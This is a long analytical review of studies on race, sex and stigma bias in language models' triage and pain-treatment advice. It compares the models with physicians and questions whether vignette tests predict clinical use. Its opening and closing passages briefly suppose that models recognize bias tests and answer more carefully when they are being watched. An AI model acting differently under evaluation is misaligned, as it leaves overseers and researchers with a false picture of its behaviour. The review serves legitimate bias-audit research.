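The choice of models is a bigger limitation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam are recent, but the three closed models are small, inexpensive ones from 2025, and the study includes none of the strongest models of late 2026. The paid answers cost less than $15 in total. More capable models may be better at ignoring irrelevant details, or they may be better at recognizing a bias test and answering carefully. This study cannot distinguish between the two.

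The audit's results may also go out of date. The answers come from November 5 to 7, and companies can change the models on their servers without notice. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked four models to decide on investments in startups and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth had kept its name and still favored founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less. A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, although the two versions of Gemma show that it would have to test that copy.

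## Emergency triage tests and what they add about sex, stigma and race

Triage means sorting emergency patients by how soon they need care. It affects pain treatment because patients who wait longer to see a clinician usually wait longer for a painkiller. Tests of triage have found clearer differences between men and women than most tests of prescribing have. They also suggest that what is written in a patient's notes can matter more than the patient's race or sex.

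Human triage is unequal too. Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, reports a study by Dana Sax and colleagues in which Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk than White patients of being undertriaged, or rated less urgent than they were. The evidence on sex is mixed. Women with heart attacks have often waited longer than men, but *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which Black men had a 41% higher risk of undertriage than White women.

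### One headache, two levels of urgency

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of a headache. It has lasted two weeks, painkillers do not relieve it, and the patient also has blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These are warning signs of high pressure inside the skull. The description is in the patient's own words, and only the age and sex at the end change. Each model answered every version 30 times and advised the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. The table gives the share of answers that advised the emergency room:

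| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gap is significant in all three models at age 25 (90 percentage points in Claude) but absent at age 65. The models' average severity ratings stayed between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every version, so a test that recorded only severity would have missed the difference in advice.

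Wong suggests that the models produce a diagnosis first and then assign the urgency that fits it. Here the diagnosis is idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause. It affects five to nine women for every man, mostly women of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it in outpatient clinics, whereas a possible brain tumor sends a patient to the emergency room. Gemini's answers fit this explanation well. It named IIH for every woman aged 25 or 38, for 8 of 30 men aged 38, and for no one aged 65.

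The other two models fit this pattern less well. Claude named IIH for all of the 25-year-olds, men included. Unlike the women's answers, the men's also listed a possible tumor or other mass in 29 of 30 runs, and 29 advised the emergency room. Among the 38-year-old women, Claude still named IIH for 26 of 30 but sent all 30 to the emergency room. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass for 10 of the 25-year-old men and sent 20 of them to the emergency room, so a suspected mass can explain at most half of those referrals.

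Wong's evidence is a correlation between diagnosis and urgency. The required answer format lists the diagnosis before the action, so the diagnosis could influence the advice that follows. Asking for the action first, or stating the diagnosis in the prompt, would test whether the diagnosis causes the gap.

### Is it bias to use a base rate?

IIH really is more common in young women, and a good doctor takes that into account. The difficulty is in what follows for urgency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has equally many young men and women, that masses and milder causes of these symptoms are equally common in both, and that IIH is eight times more common in women:

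| Cause of the symptoms | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor or other mass | 10 | 10 |
| IIH | 10 | 80 |
| Something less urgent | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 170 |

A man with these symptoms has a 10% chance of a mass, and a woman has a 5.9% chance (10/170). If only a mass justified a trip to the emergency room, the woman's case would be somewhat less urgent. A rule that sent everyone with a chance above 8% would then send every man and no women, so the ten women with a mass would all have to wait. Such a rule can turn a small difference in probability into a very large difference in advice, and it is close to what Claude did for 25-year-old patients.

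But IIH can permanently damage a patient's sight, and Wong argues that it needs urgent investigation too. If so, urgency should depend on the chance of having either condition, which is 20% for the man and 53% for the woman, so the base rate makes the woman's case more urgent. It is sound medicine to consider a patient's sex when ranking the possible diagnoses, but treating these symptoms as less urgent because of it looks like bias.

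This conclusion depends on how quickly a patient with suspected IIH needs to be seen. Wong did not ask clinicians to judge the case and acknowledges that the study cannot show whether the men's or the women's referral rate is closer to correct. Many of the answers that advised women to make an appointment also recommended a prompt or urgent evaluation, so the difference in delay may be smaller than the percentages suggest.

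The experiment also covers only one case, in which a diagnosis strongly linked to young women is plausible. Thirty runs per version show that the very large gap is not random variation, but they don't show how often such gaps occur or whether they occur with other symptoms.

Wong did not test painkiller recommendations, but the result reveals a gap in the studies that did. The cases in Q-Pain and the Mount Sinai study mostly state the diagnosis, for example a fractured vertebra or a kidney stone. A model that already has the diagnosis can't choose a less serious one because the patient is a woman. Many people who ask a chatbot about pain don't have a diagnosis yet. A test that reflects their situation would describe only the symptoms, such as pain in the lower abdomen, and record the model's diagnosis, urgency rating and choice of painkiller for each case.

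### Gender swaps in 9,346 emergency cases

Young and Matthews (2026) published a much broader test, *EQUITRIAGE*, a month before Wong's. They turned emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center into short cases with the patient's age, complaint, vital signs, history and medications, and added an invented first name. They then made a second version of each case, changing only the gender and the name. Five models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

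The level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Young and Matthews also report the ratio of flips against women to flips against men, from which one can work out how many pairs went each way:

| Model | Pairs that flipped | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Net effect against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | +4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | +1.7 points |
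| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | +0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points |

The net effect is statistically significant for DeepSeek, Gemini and Nemotron. Nemotron has by far the highest flip rate, but its net effect is about the same size as Gemini's and slightly favors women.

Much of the flipping may be random variation. Young and Matthews repeated an identical prompt only for Gemini, whose answers changed 0.4% of the time. But they also ran all the cases with the name, age and gender removed, which should make the two versions of each pair identical. The answers still differed in 11.9% of pairs for DeepSeek, 13.5% for Mistral and 63.5% for Nemotron, about as often as in the ordinary flip tests or more often. Young and Matthews interpret this as evidence that blinding failed to help these models,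 but a simpler explanation is that the models often answer the same prompt differently. Removing age could also make some cases less clear and add to the variation.

The direction of the flips is better evidence. DeepSeek's flips went against women about twice as often as against men, but split evenly when the identity was removed. The gender word seems to cause this, because changing only that word still produced 1.57 flips against women for each one against men, while swapping a name for another of the same gender produced flips in no consistent direction.

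Young and Matthews call their effects much larger than the one Guerra-Adames and colleagues found in records from Bordeaux, where a model gave the female version a less urgent level about 2.1% more often. But Young and Matthews are comparing ratios of flips with a percentage. Their net effects, 1.7 points for Gemini and 4.4 points for DeepSeek, are a closer match to the Bordeaux figure.

### Chest pain and other complaints

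In both models that disadvantaged women, the bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man as less urgent in 10, a ratio of about 9 to 1. Gemini's ratio was 4.8 to 1. For abdominal pain, the ratios were 2.4 to 1 in DeepSeek and 1.8 to 1 in Gemini. DeepSeek's ratio for pain elsewhere was 2.3 to 1.

Heart disease tends to appear earlier in men, which might explain part of the chest-pain result. If that were the main reason, the gap should be widest among younger patients. But across all complaints, Gemini's ratio rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for those 65 or over. Young and Matthews suggest that the models may attribute older women's symptoms to harmless causes such as muscle pain or anxiety, but they did not test this.

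The age pattern is also the reverse of Wong's, in which the gap disappeared at 65. The two results are compatible because Wong's case involves a disease of young women, while *EQUITRIAGE* averages over many complaints. Together, they mean that no simple rule, such as "models undertriage young women", holds across cases.

A hospital could easily miss a bias like DeepSeek's. Young and Matthews checked how often patients at each urgency level needed admission, and DeepSeek's rates for men and women never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points, because a net shift in about four of every 100 cases hardly changes such averages. Telling the models to ignore demographics isn't a dependable remedy. It reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged, and the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano roughly tripled.

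Young and Matthews' later audit of pain treatment found no consistent difference between men and women. This doesn't contradict *EQUITRIAGE*, because the two studies tested different models and the audit's main evidence came from 50 cases, too few to detect a net effect of two to four points in most models. The audit's cases also left less doubt about the cause of the pain. A woman with chest or abdominal pain could therefore get the same painkiller as a man, but later. Nobody has tested triage and pain treatment decisions together in these models.

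### Words that cast doubt on the patient

A patient's identity can also affect care through the words that clinicians choose. The comparison of neutral and stigmatizing notes by Huang and colleagues includes one case that is directly about opioids. A man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, comes to the emergency department with pain of 10 out of 10. The model chooses between ketorolac, which is not an opioid, and three opioid options, of which the strongest is 4 mg of hydromorphone. Some of the differences between the two versions are:

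| Neutral note | Stigmatizing note |
|---|---|
| Has chosen not to receive exchange transfusions | Has refused exchange transfusions |
| Sometimes needs more oxycodone than prescribed | Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early |
| Has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them | Is "narcotic dependent" and often in the emergency department |

Across the four conditions Huang and colleagues tested, a single stigmatizing sentence shifted the models' decisions toward less treatment, and more sentences shifted them further. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms reduced treatment the most. The choice of painkiller for sickle cell disease changed less than the decisions for obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, even though the models' attitudes worsened the most for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues think that standard treatment protocols for sickle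 cell pain may have limited the effect. Decisions changed the most for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm. As in Wong's experiment, the models seem easier to sway when the facts leave more room for judgment.

Stigmatizing wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. The comparison somewhat favors wording, because a note could contain up to 21 stigmatizing phrases but only one label for race. The sickle cell patient was always Black, so that case can't show whether race changes the choice of opioid.

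Some of the rewording also changes the facts. One note has "frequently" where the other has "sometimes", and the stigmatizing note omits that the man typically needs opioids for his crises. These differences could reasonably affect a model's answer. The highest dose is also not clearly the best answer, although Huang and colleagues give it the top score. The man already takes a lot of oxycodone, so he may need a large dose, but he is asleep when the second note begins, and sleepiness can be a sign of too much opioid.

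Even so, the experiment supports the concern that a model could ignore race and sex and still treat patients unequally. Markowitz found that physicians write differently about different groups, and a model could respond to those differences. To measure this, researchers would have to give a model real notes about comparable patients, removing race and sex but keeping the clinician's wording.

Prompting the model to reason more before answering reduced the effect of the wording but did not eliminate it. Prompting it to rewrite the note in neutral language first helped less.

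### Checking priorities against what happened

Most bias tests can show that a model treats two patients differently, but not which decision was wrong. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas addressed this problem in October 2026 by using real patients whose outcomes they knew. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the method:

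1. The researchers take two emergency patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, one of whom later deteriorated.
2. A model reads both summaries and chooses which patient should have priority. With only neutral clinical information, all three models that they tested chose the patient who later deteriorated well above half the time.
3. The researchers add one detail to that patient's summary, such as a history of psychiatric emergencies, and ask again.
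4. If the model now prefers the other patient, the detail has caused a harmful change, because the patient who got worse would have waited longer.

The study made 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail, using records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess. In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) reports that describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

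This kind of evidence is rare. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and found that the results on equity were projected from assumptions, not observed.

Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatizing wordings, and the stigmatizing one did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. In one comparison especially relevant to pain, the neutral version is "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and the stigmatizing version describes active heroin use, most recently that day. But someone who used heroin hours ago has different immediate medical risks from someone in stable treatment, so the effect can't come from tone alone.

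Knowing which patient got worse also doesn't show whether a detail such as frequent visits helps predict it. In the design above, the detail always goes to the patient who later got worse, so any drop in that patient's priority counts as harm. But frequent visitors might be less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally ill. If so, a model that gave them lower priority would be right on average and still fail in these pairs. To check this, researchers would have to compare how often real frequent visitors and other patients deteriorate.

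### Why a race effect might not count as harm

The finding on race seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, who found that all five open models they tested changed some triage decisions when the patient's race changed. In 120 real emergency cases, changing the patient's race from White to Black altered the urgency level in 6% to 11% of answers. Most of these changes rated the Black patient as more urgent (99 more urgent and 11 less urgent in Llama, 80 and 25 in Qwen3). The net shift toward greater urgency was about 3 to 7 answers per 100. It persisted when five copies of a model were given one another's answers before making a joint decision.

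The two results can both be true. In Jarrett and colleagues' test, a label that raises a patient's priority causes no harm when it is added to the patient who later got worse, but it would cause harm if added to the healthier patient, who might then be seen first. Finding "no consistent harm" from a race label therefore doesn't rule out an effect. A full test would add each label to both patients in turn.

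Neither result shows how the models would recommend painkillers. A higher place in the queue should shorten the wait for pain relief, but the choice of drug is a separate decision and can be biased in the opposite direction. In the Mount Sinai study, for instance, the models rated unhoused patients as riskier but recommended opioids to them more often.

### What an outcome test of pain advice would need

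Deterioration is the wrong outcome for judging pain treatment, because a patient with a kidney stone can be in agony without being in danger. A model is right to give priority to someone with a failing heart. A comparable test for pain might pair two patients who reported the same pain on arrival, one of whom still had severe pain hours later, and have the model choose which of them needs the stronger drug. Another test might detect overtreatment by using patients who became dangerously drowsy after an opioid.

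Records of whether patients are still in pain would be harder to interpret than records of deterioration, because continuing pain depends partly on the treatment staff gave, and staff have treated some groups less fully than others. Guzikevits and colleagues also found that nurses recorded women's pain scores less often than men's, so a test that relied on recorded scores would leave out more women than men.

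## Whether vignette results carry over to clinical use

Almost all the results so far come from written cases that researchers sent to a model, and the answers did not affect any patient's pain medication. Some features of these vignettes probably exaggerate the bias that patients would experience, and others probably hide it. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether a doctor or a patient at home is using the model.

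### Where models already influence pain treatment

Many patients ask chatbots directly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a feature that lets patients connect their medical records to ChatGPT, according to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), a newsletter for clinicians. A chatbot can't prescribe morphine, but its answer may affect whether someone in pain sees a doctor and what they ask for.

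Clinicians use models for advice too. In December 2026 the company OpenEvidence began offering US medical practices a free chatbot that can read the patient's chart. The company says that more than 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, now draw on the chart. As Seugling points out, the announcement includes no data on accuracy or on what happened to patients.

Utah has gone further and lets AI systems handle some prescriptions themselves. State and federal law would not normally allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it won't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). None of the state's prescribing pilots appears to cover opioids:

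| Pilot | What the AI does | Limits that matter for pain |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions from a list of nearly 200 common drugs | No new prescriptions, and no controlled or addictive drugs |
| Legion | Renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | No controlled drugs |
| Nolla | Issues first prescriptions for acne | Acne treatments only |

The limits on Doctronic come from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and those on Legion from the Utah Department of Commerce. JD Supra's legal summary, *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, adds that Doctronic's pilot excludes all pain medication, so it would not cover non-opioid painkillers either. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's AI works under three stages of physician review.

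ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added two other pilots in October 2026, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Pelvic floor therapy is a common treatment for pelvic pain, but it consists mainly of exercises and physical therapy. A biased model in Utah's pilots therefore could not deny anyone an opioid on its own. For now, it is more likely to cause harm through advice that a doctor or patient acts on.

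### The doctor makes the final decision

A biased recommendation does no harm if the doctor ignores it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied how 50 US physicians responded to advice from GPT-4. Each physician watched a video of an actor describing possible heart trouble. Half, chosen at random, saw a White man and the other half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians knew that the study was about AI advice but not that the patient's race and gender varied.

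They answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For the first two questions, everyone saw the same advice, which the researchers had generated beforehand. For the other two, the physicians could ask the chatbot whatever they liked. The scores show the share of correct answers:

| Patient in the video | Before GPT-4's help | After | Improvement |
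|---|---|---|---|
| White man (25 physicians) | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman (25 physicians) | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

Goh and colleagues concluded that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. The improvement is clear, but the evidence on bias is weaker. If we assume that physicians' individual gains had a standard deviation of 0.9 questions, a trial with 25 physicians per group would usually detect a difference in gains only if it was about 0.7 questions or more (2.80 × 0.9 × √(2/25)), which is as large as the average gain. The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as a share of errors removed. Both groups gained 18 points, but this removed about a third of the errors for the White man and nearly half of those for the Black woman.

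More importantly, the trial didn't test what happens when a model is biased. The researchers checked that GPT-4 made similar suggestions whatever race or gender they stated, so the physicians in both groups received much the same advice. It is unknown whether they would have noticed and rejected worse advice for one of the patients. On balance, they corrected about two in five of their wrong answers, which shows that they were willing to follow the model's good advice, so they might have followed bad advice too.

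The case was also about the heart rather than pain relief. GPT-4 had an advantage because it received a written description of a heart tracing that the physicians had to read themselves. Goh and colleagues think this advantage is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the patient's overall risk category would have been the same without the finding from the tracing.

### How advice and judgment combine

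The effect of a model on unequal care depends on the doctor's own bias as well as the model's. Suppose doctors adopt the model's answer for a share *f* of patients and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. If *f* is the same for both groups of patients, then:

> final gap = *f* × (model's gap) + (1 − *f*) × (doctors' gap)

The first row of this table uses the rates that UCSF found in US emergency departments. The other rows are invented. They assume that doctors adopt the model's answer 40% of the time, unless stated otherwise:

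| Situation | White patients | Black patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 31% | 23% | 8 points |
| Model recommends opioids equally often (31% for both) | 31% | 26.2% | 4.8 points |
| Model has a smaller gap than the doctors (31% and 28%) | 31% | 25% | 6 points |
| Model recommends equally, but doctors adopt its answer only 20% of the time for Black patients | 31% | 24.6% | 6.4 points |

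In this example, the biased model narrows the gap because it is less biased than the doctors. The same model would create a gap of 1.2 points (0.4 × 3) among doctors who had none. To predict the effect on care, a hospital would therefore need to know both the results of a vignette test and how its own doctors treat each group.

The last row is a serious concern because doctors may use the same information differently for different patients. This may have happened in a trial on opioid prescribing described by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the patients had very low opioid risk scores, which should have reassured their clinicians. The researchers suggest, as one explanation of their results, that clinicians applied this information in a biased way to Black and White patients, but they did not establish that this was the cause. If it was, a tool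 can give fair information and still leave care unequal.

Human review also works less well if the doctor and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Seugling describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out. In pain treatment, both could underestimate the same patients' pain, since models learn partly from what clinicians write. The doctor would then see the biased advice as confirmation. A patient who asks a chatbot at home has no doctor to correct it.

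### Labels, charts and the published record

A single mention of the patient's race might have less effect in a real chart, which can run to thousands of words, than in a 60-word vignette, where the phrase "Black woman" is prominent. If so, the bias measured with vignettes is larger than the bias that stated race would cause in practice.

Besides a label giving the patient's race or gender, a chart may include the patient's name, address, insurance, previous visits and earlier clinicians' notes. Huang and colleagues found that stigmatizing wording changed models' decisions much more than race or sex did. Most pain vignettes leave such wording out, but tools that read the chart, such as OpenEvidence's, will routinely process it. A prominent label may also make a model answer more carefully. Researchers could measure both effects by adding the same label to a short vignette and to a full chart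 about the same patient.

Published studies may also make bias look more common than it is, because a study that finds bias is easier to publish than one that finds none. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*. They reported that 22 of the studies found bias and called such bias "pervasive", but acknowledge that a lack of published negative studies may have inflated this figure.

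The review's count of studies that found bias is doubtful. It reports racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11 studies, but its summary table describes two of those 11 as finding no significant bias and a third as finding no significant bias in diagnosis. Across all 24 studies, the table lists four with minimal or no bias, while the text reports two.

Many of the studies also cover subjects that have little to do with treating patients, such as recommendation letters, student advising, Spanish adjectives and legal text. Seven tested versions of BERT, an older kind of model that mostly classifies text. Only one study in the review, Zack and colleagues' test of GPT-4, is among the pain experiments covered here. The review provides good evidence that language models often reproduce stereotypes, but very little evidence of how often a current chatbot would recommend the wrong painkiller because of a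 patient's race or sex.

### How patients write

Most pain vignettes are written in a clinician's tidy English, while patients' own messages contain typing errors, slang and doubt. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences change a model's advice. They took messages from an online medical forum and a set of cancer cases, excluded sex-specific conditions, and rewrote each one in nine ways. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered the original and rewritten versions. The researchers recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other medical resource.

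They also sampled answers to the original messages repeatedly and subtracted the changes that occurred by chance. The figures below are what remained for the advice to manage at home:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or colloquial language | +12.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Hesitant, anxious language | +9.8 points | +2.3 points |
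| Gender swapped | +7.8 points | +5.1 points |
| Typing errors | +7.0 points | +1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 points | +3.1 points |

Extra spaces, which contain no medical information, changed the advice almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did. Much of the gender result may therefore reflect how easily any change in the text alters a model's answer, rather than a specific response to gender. Logé and colleagues had proposed controls of this kind for Q-Pain.

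*The Medium is the Message* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in how often the advice changed, in either direction. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* gives this figure as the increase in suggestions to manage at home, but changes toward managing at home rose by about 5 points. Overall accuracy did not change, so other answers must have improved as these got worse. Gourabathina and colleagues say they do not expect any particular change to occur reliably.

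Writing style could still produce a sex bias that ordinary vignettes miss. Earlier research associates hesitant and colorful language with female writers, so a model that responds to tone could treat women differently even when their sex isn't stated. After most of the rewrites, the models advised women more often than men not to see a clinician, including when a doctor would have advised a visit. When the rewrite added extra spaces, answers to women contained about 7% more errors than answers to men. After the researchers removed all gender markers, there were also gaps between patients the models guessed were male and those they guessed were female.

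These gaps are weaker evidence than a counterfactual pair would provide, because the men and women had written about different problems, which may partly explain the gaps. The smallest of the four models, Llama 3 8B, also rewrote the messages for tone and gender, then judged what all the models' answers recommended. Errors in either task could have affected the results. The study did not vary race or measure painkiller recommendations.

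Pain poses a further problem because a patient's tone also indicates how bad it is. Someone who writes "I'm in agony" is reporting worse pain than someone who writes "it's a bit sore", and a doctor should respond to that difference. A test of whether writing style affects pain treatment would need to fix the severity, for example by stating that the patient cannot sleep or walk, and vary only the grammar, spelling or slang.

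### Are doctors any steadier?

If doctors respond to tone as much as a model does, the model's sensitivity to tone is no reason to avoid it. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when gender or style changed. In a larger comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues collected 7,356 judgments from ten physicians and about 226,000 answers from five models. No physician saw more than one version of a case.

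On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient's language was more colorful. In GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, changing the tone reduced accuracy more than changing the patient's gender. A test that varies only the patient's gender could therefore make these models look more consistent than they would be with real messages.

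Rewriting a message can accidentally change its medical meaning, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Average accuracy across the four kinds of rewriting rose by 0.8 points for physicians but fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13 for Qwen2.5. This comparison favors the physicians, because the researchers chose cases where the physicians' decisions were stable. It still shows that the models changed their advice in cases where most doctors saw no reason to.

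The two Gourabathina studies differ on how rewriting messages affects the amount of care models recommend. In the 2025 study, rewriting led the models to wrongly tell more patients to stay at home. In the 2026 study, the models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and rewriting increased this tendency. The studies used different models and different ways of judging the answers. Together they are good evidence that writing style affects advice, but not that unusual writing generally leads to less care.

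### When real people hold the conversation

A vignette gives a model all the relevant facts at once, whereas in a conversation the patient has to supply them. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios and asked what kind of care each one called for and which conditions might explain the symptoms. The ten scenarios included kidney stones and gallstones, both of which are painful. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use at home.

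| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing the right level of care than people without one, and worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. In an extreme case, two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

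A model can therefore treat two complete vignettes identically in a bias test and still serve two groups of patients unequally. If women expect doctors to dismiss their pain, for example, they might describe it differently or be slower to act on advice to seek help. Bean and colleagues' main results do not separate participants by race or sex, so they neither support nor rule out such a gap. They do show that the wording of the conversation matters a great deal, so a small bias on a complete vignette does not reliably predict what patients will experience.

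The participants were not ill, and someone in severe pain may be more careful or less able to type. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may generate better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

Longer conversations do not necessarily make a model more sensitive to style. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) also tested models in conversation, using a separate set of diagnostic cases. Typing errors, swapped genders and similar changes lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in conversations of several turns and 7.5 points when the model received the whole case at once. These figures don't support their claim that problems were worse in conversation.

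The patients in those conversations were AI agents, which are poor substitutes for people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model playing the patient, accuracy at naming conditions rose to 60.7%. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users were either right about the level of care in all ten trials or wrong in all ten. How often they named conditions correctly in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. A bias test that uses simulated Black and White patients would be cheap, but its results could be equally misleading.

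### Do doctors' vignette answers match their practice?

Researchers used vignettes to test doctors long before they used them to test chatbots, and checked the answers against real visits. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) tested 20 physicians with vignettes and with unannounced visits from trained actors, who presented matching cases and recorded what the physicians did. The physicians met 76.2% of the criteria for good practice in the visits and 71.0% in the vignettes. Medical records of the same visits showed only 65.6%, so the vignettes came closer to actual care than the records did. A larger study found the same order, with scores of 73% for visits, 68% for vignettes and 63% for records, according to UCSF (2004).

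These studies measured overall quality of care, not bias, and a method that measures quality accurately can still measure bias wrongly. Suppose the physicians had met 81% of the criteria for White patients and 71% for Black patients in real visits, but 71% for both in vignettes. With equal numbers of patients, the averages would be 76% for visits and 71% for vignettes, almost exactly as in the study from 2000, but the vignettes would not have shown the ten-point racial gap.

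Vignette scores may also differ from the quality of care in real visits. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* compared how the same providers in seven Chinese cities handled visits from actors posing as patients and simulated patients on a computer. Agreement between the two methods, where 1 is perfect, was 0.37 for taking a medical history, 0.27 for physical examination and about zero for ordering tests. The simulation was interactive, unlike an ordinary vignette, and researchers could match only 146 pairs of scores from 720 visits. *Surveys in clinical research*, a guide to methods, notes that most of the evidence for vignettes comes from low-risk conditions.

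Vignette studies of racial bias and observations of practice often give different results. In *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias*, Dehon, Weiss and colleagues (2017) found nine studies that compared physicians' implicit bias with their clinical decisions, most of them using vignettes. Only two found a link, both with low-quality evidence. Dehon and colleagues concluded that many physicians have an implicit preference for White people, but that it does not appear to affect their decisions.

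The field experiment on cancer pain that Akhras and colleagues cite had a different result. In *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021) sent Black and White actors to 90 physicians in their own offices. The actors said they had advanced lung cancer and bone pain that their current opioids did not control. The physicians had agreed to take part but did not know when an actor would come, and they recognized the actor in only 15% of visits. They wrote no opioid prescription in 22% of visits by White actors and 30% of visits by Black actors. With only 181 visits, this eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

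The main result was that physicians with more implicit bias favored White patients when prescribing opioids, while those with less bias favored Black patients (*p* = 0.029). Fiscella and colleagues suggest that doctors reason more deliberately about a vignette than about a patient in the room, so vignettes may miss a bias that affects real care. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment needs repeating because it tested seven outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would have required a *p*-value below about 0.007.

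Goh and colleagues' trial is another reason to be careful with human vignettes. Before seeing any AI advice, its physicians were more accurate for the Black woman than for the White man, although an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. One explanation the researchers offer is that the physicians behaved differently because someone was watching them on a video call.

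### Could a model recognize the test?

Fatigue and time pressure, the usual reasons for a doctor to act differently in practice than in a vignette test, don't affect a language model. A model that reads a typed summary in a clinic is also doing much the same task as in a vignette test. Vignettes may therefore predict clinical behavior better for models than for doctors. This advantage disappears if the model answers differently when a prompt looks like a test.

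Models can recognize that they are being tested in some formats, as Vohra and Ravikiran found when they asked models to rank applications that were identical except for the names. A model that sees one patient at a time has less evidence of a test because it has no second patient to compare. But it may still recognize one, because a short case that states the patient's race for no medical reason and requires an answer in a fixed format does not look much like a doctor's question.

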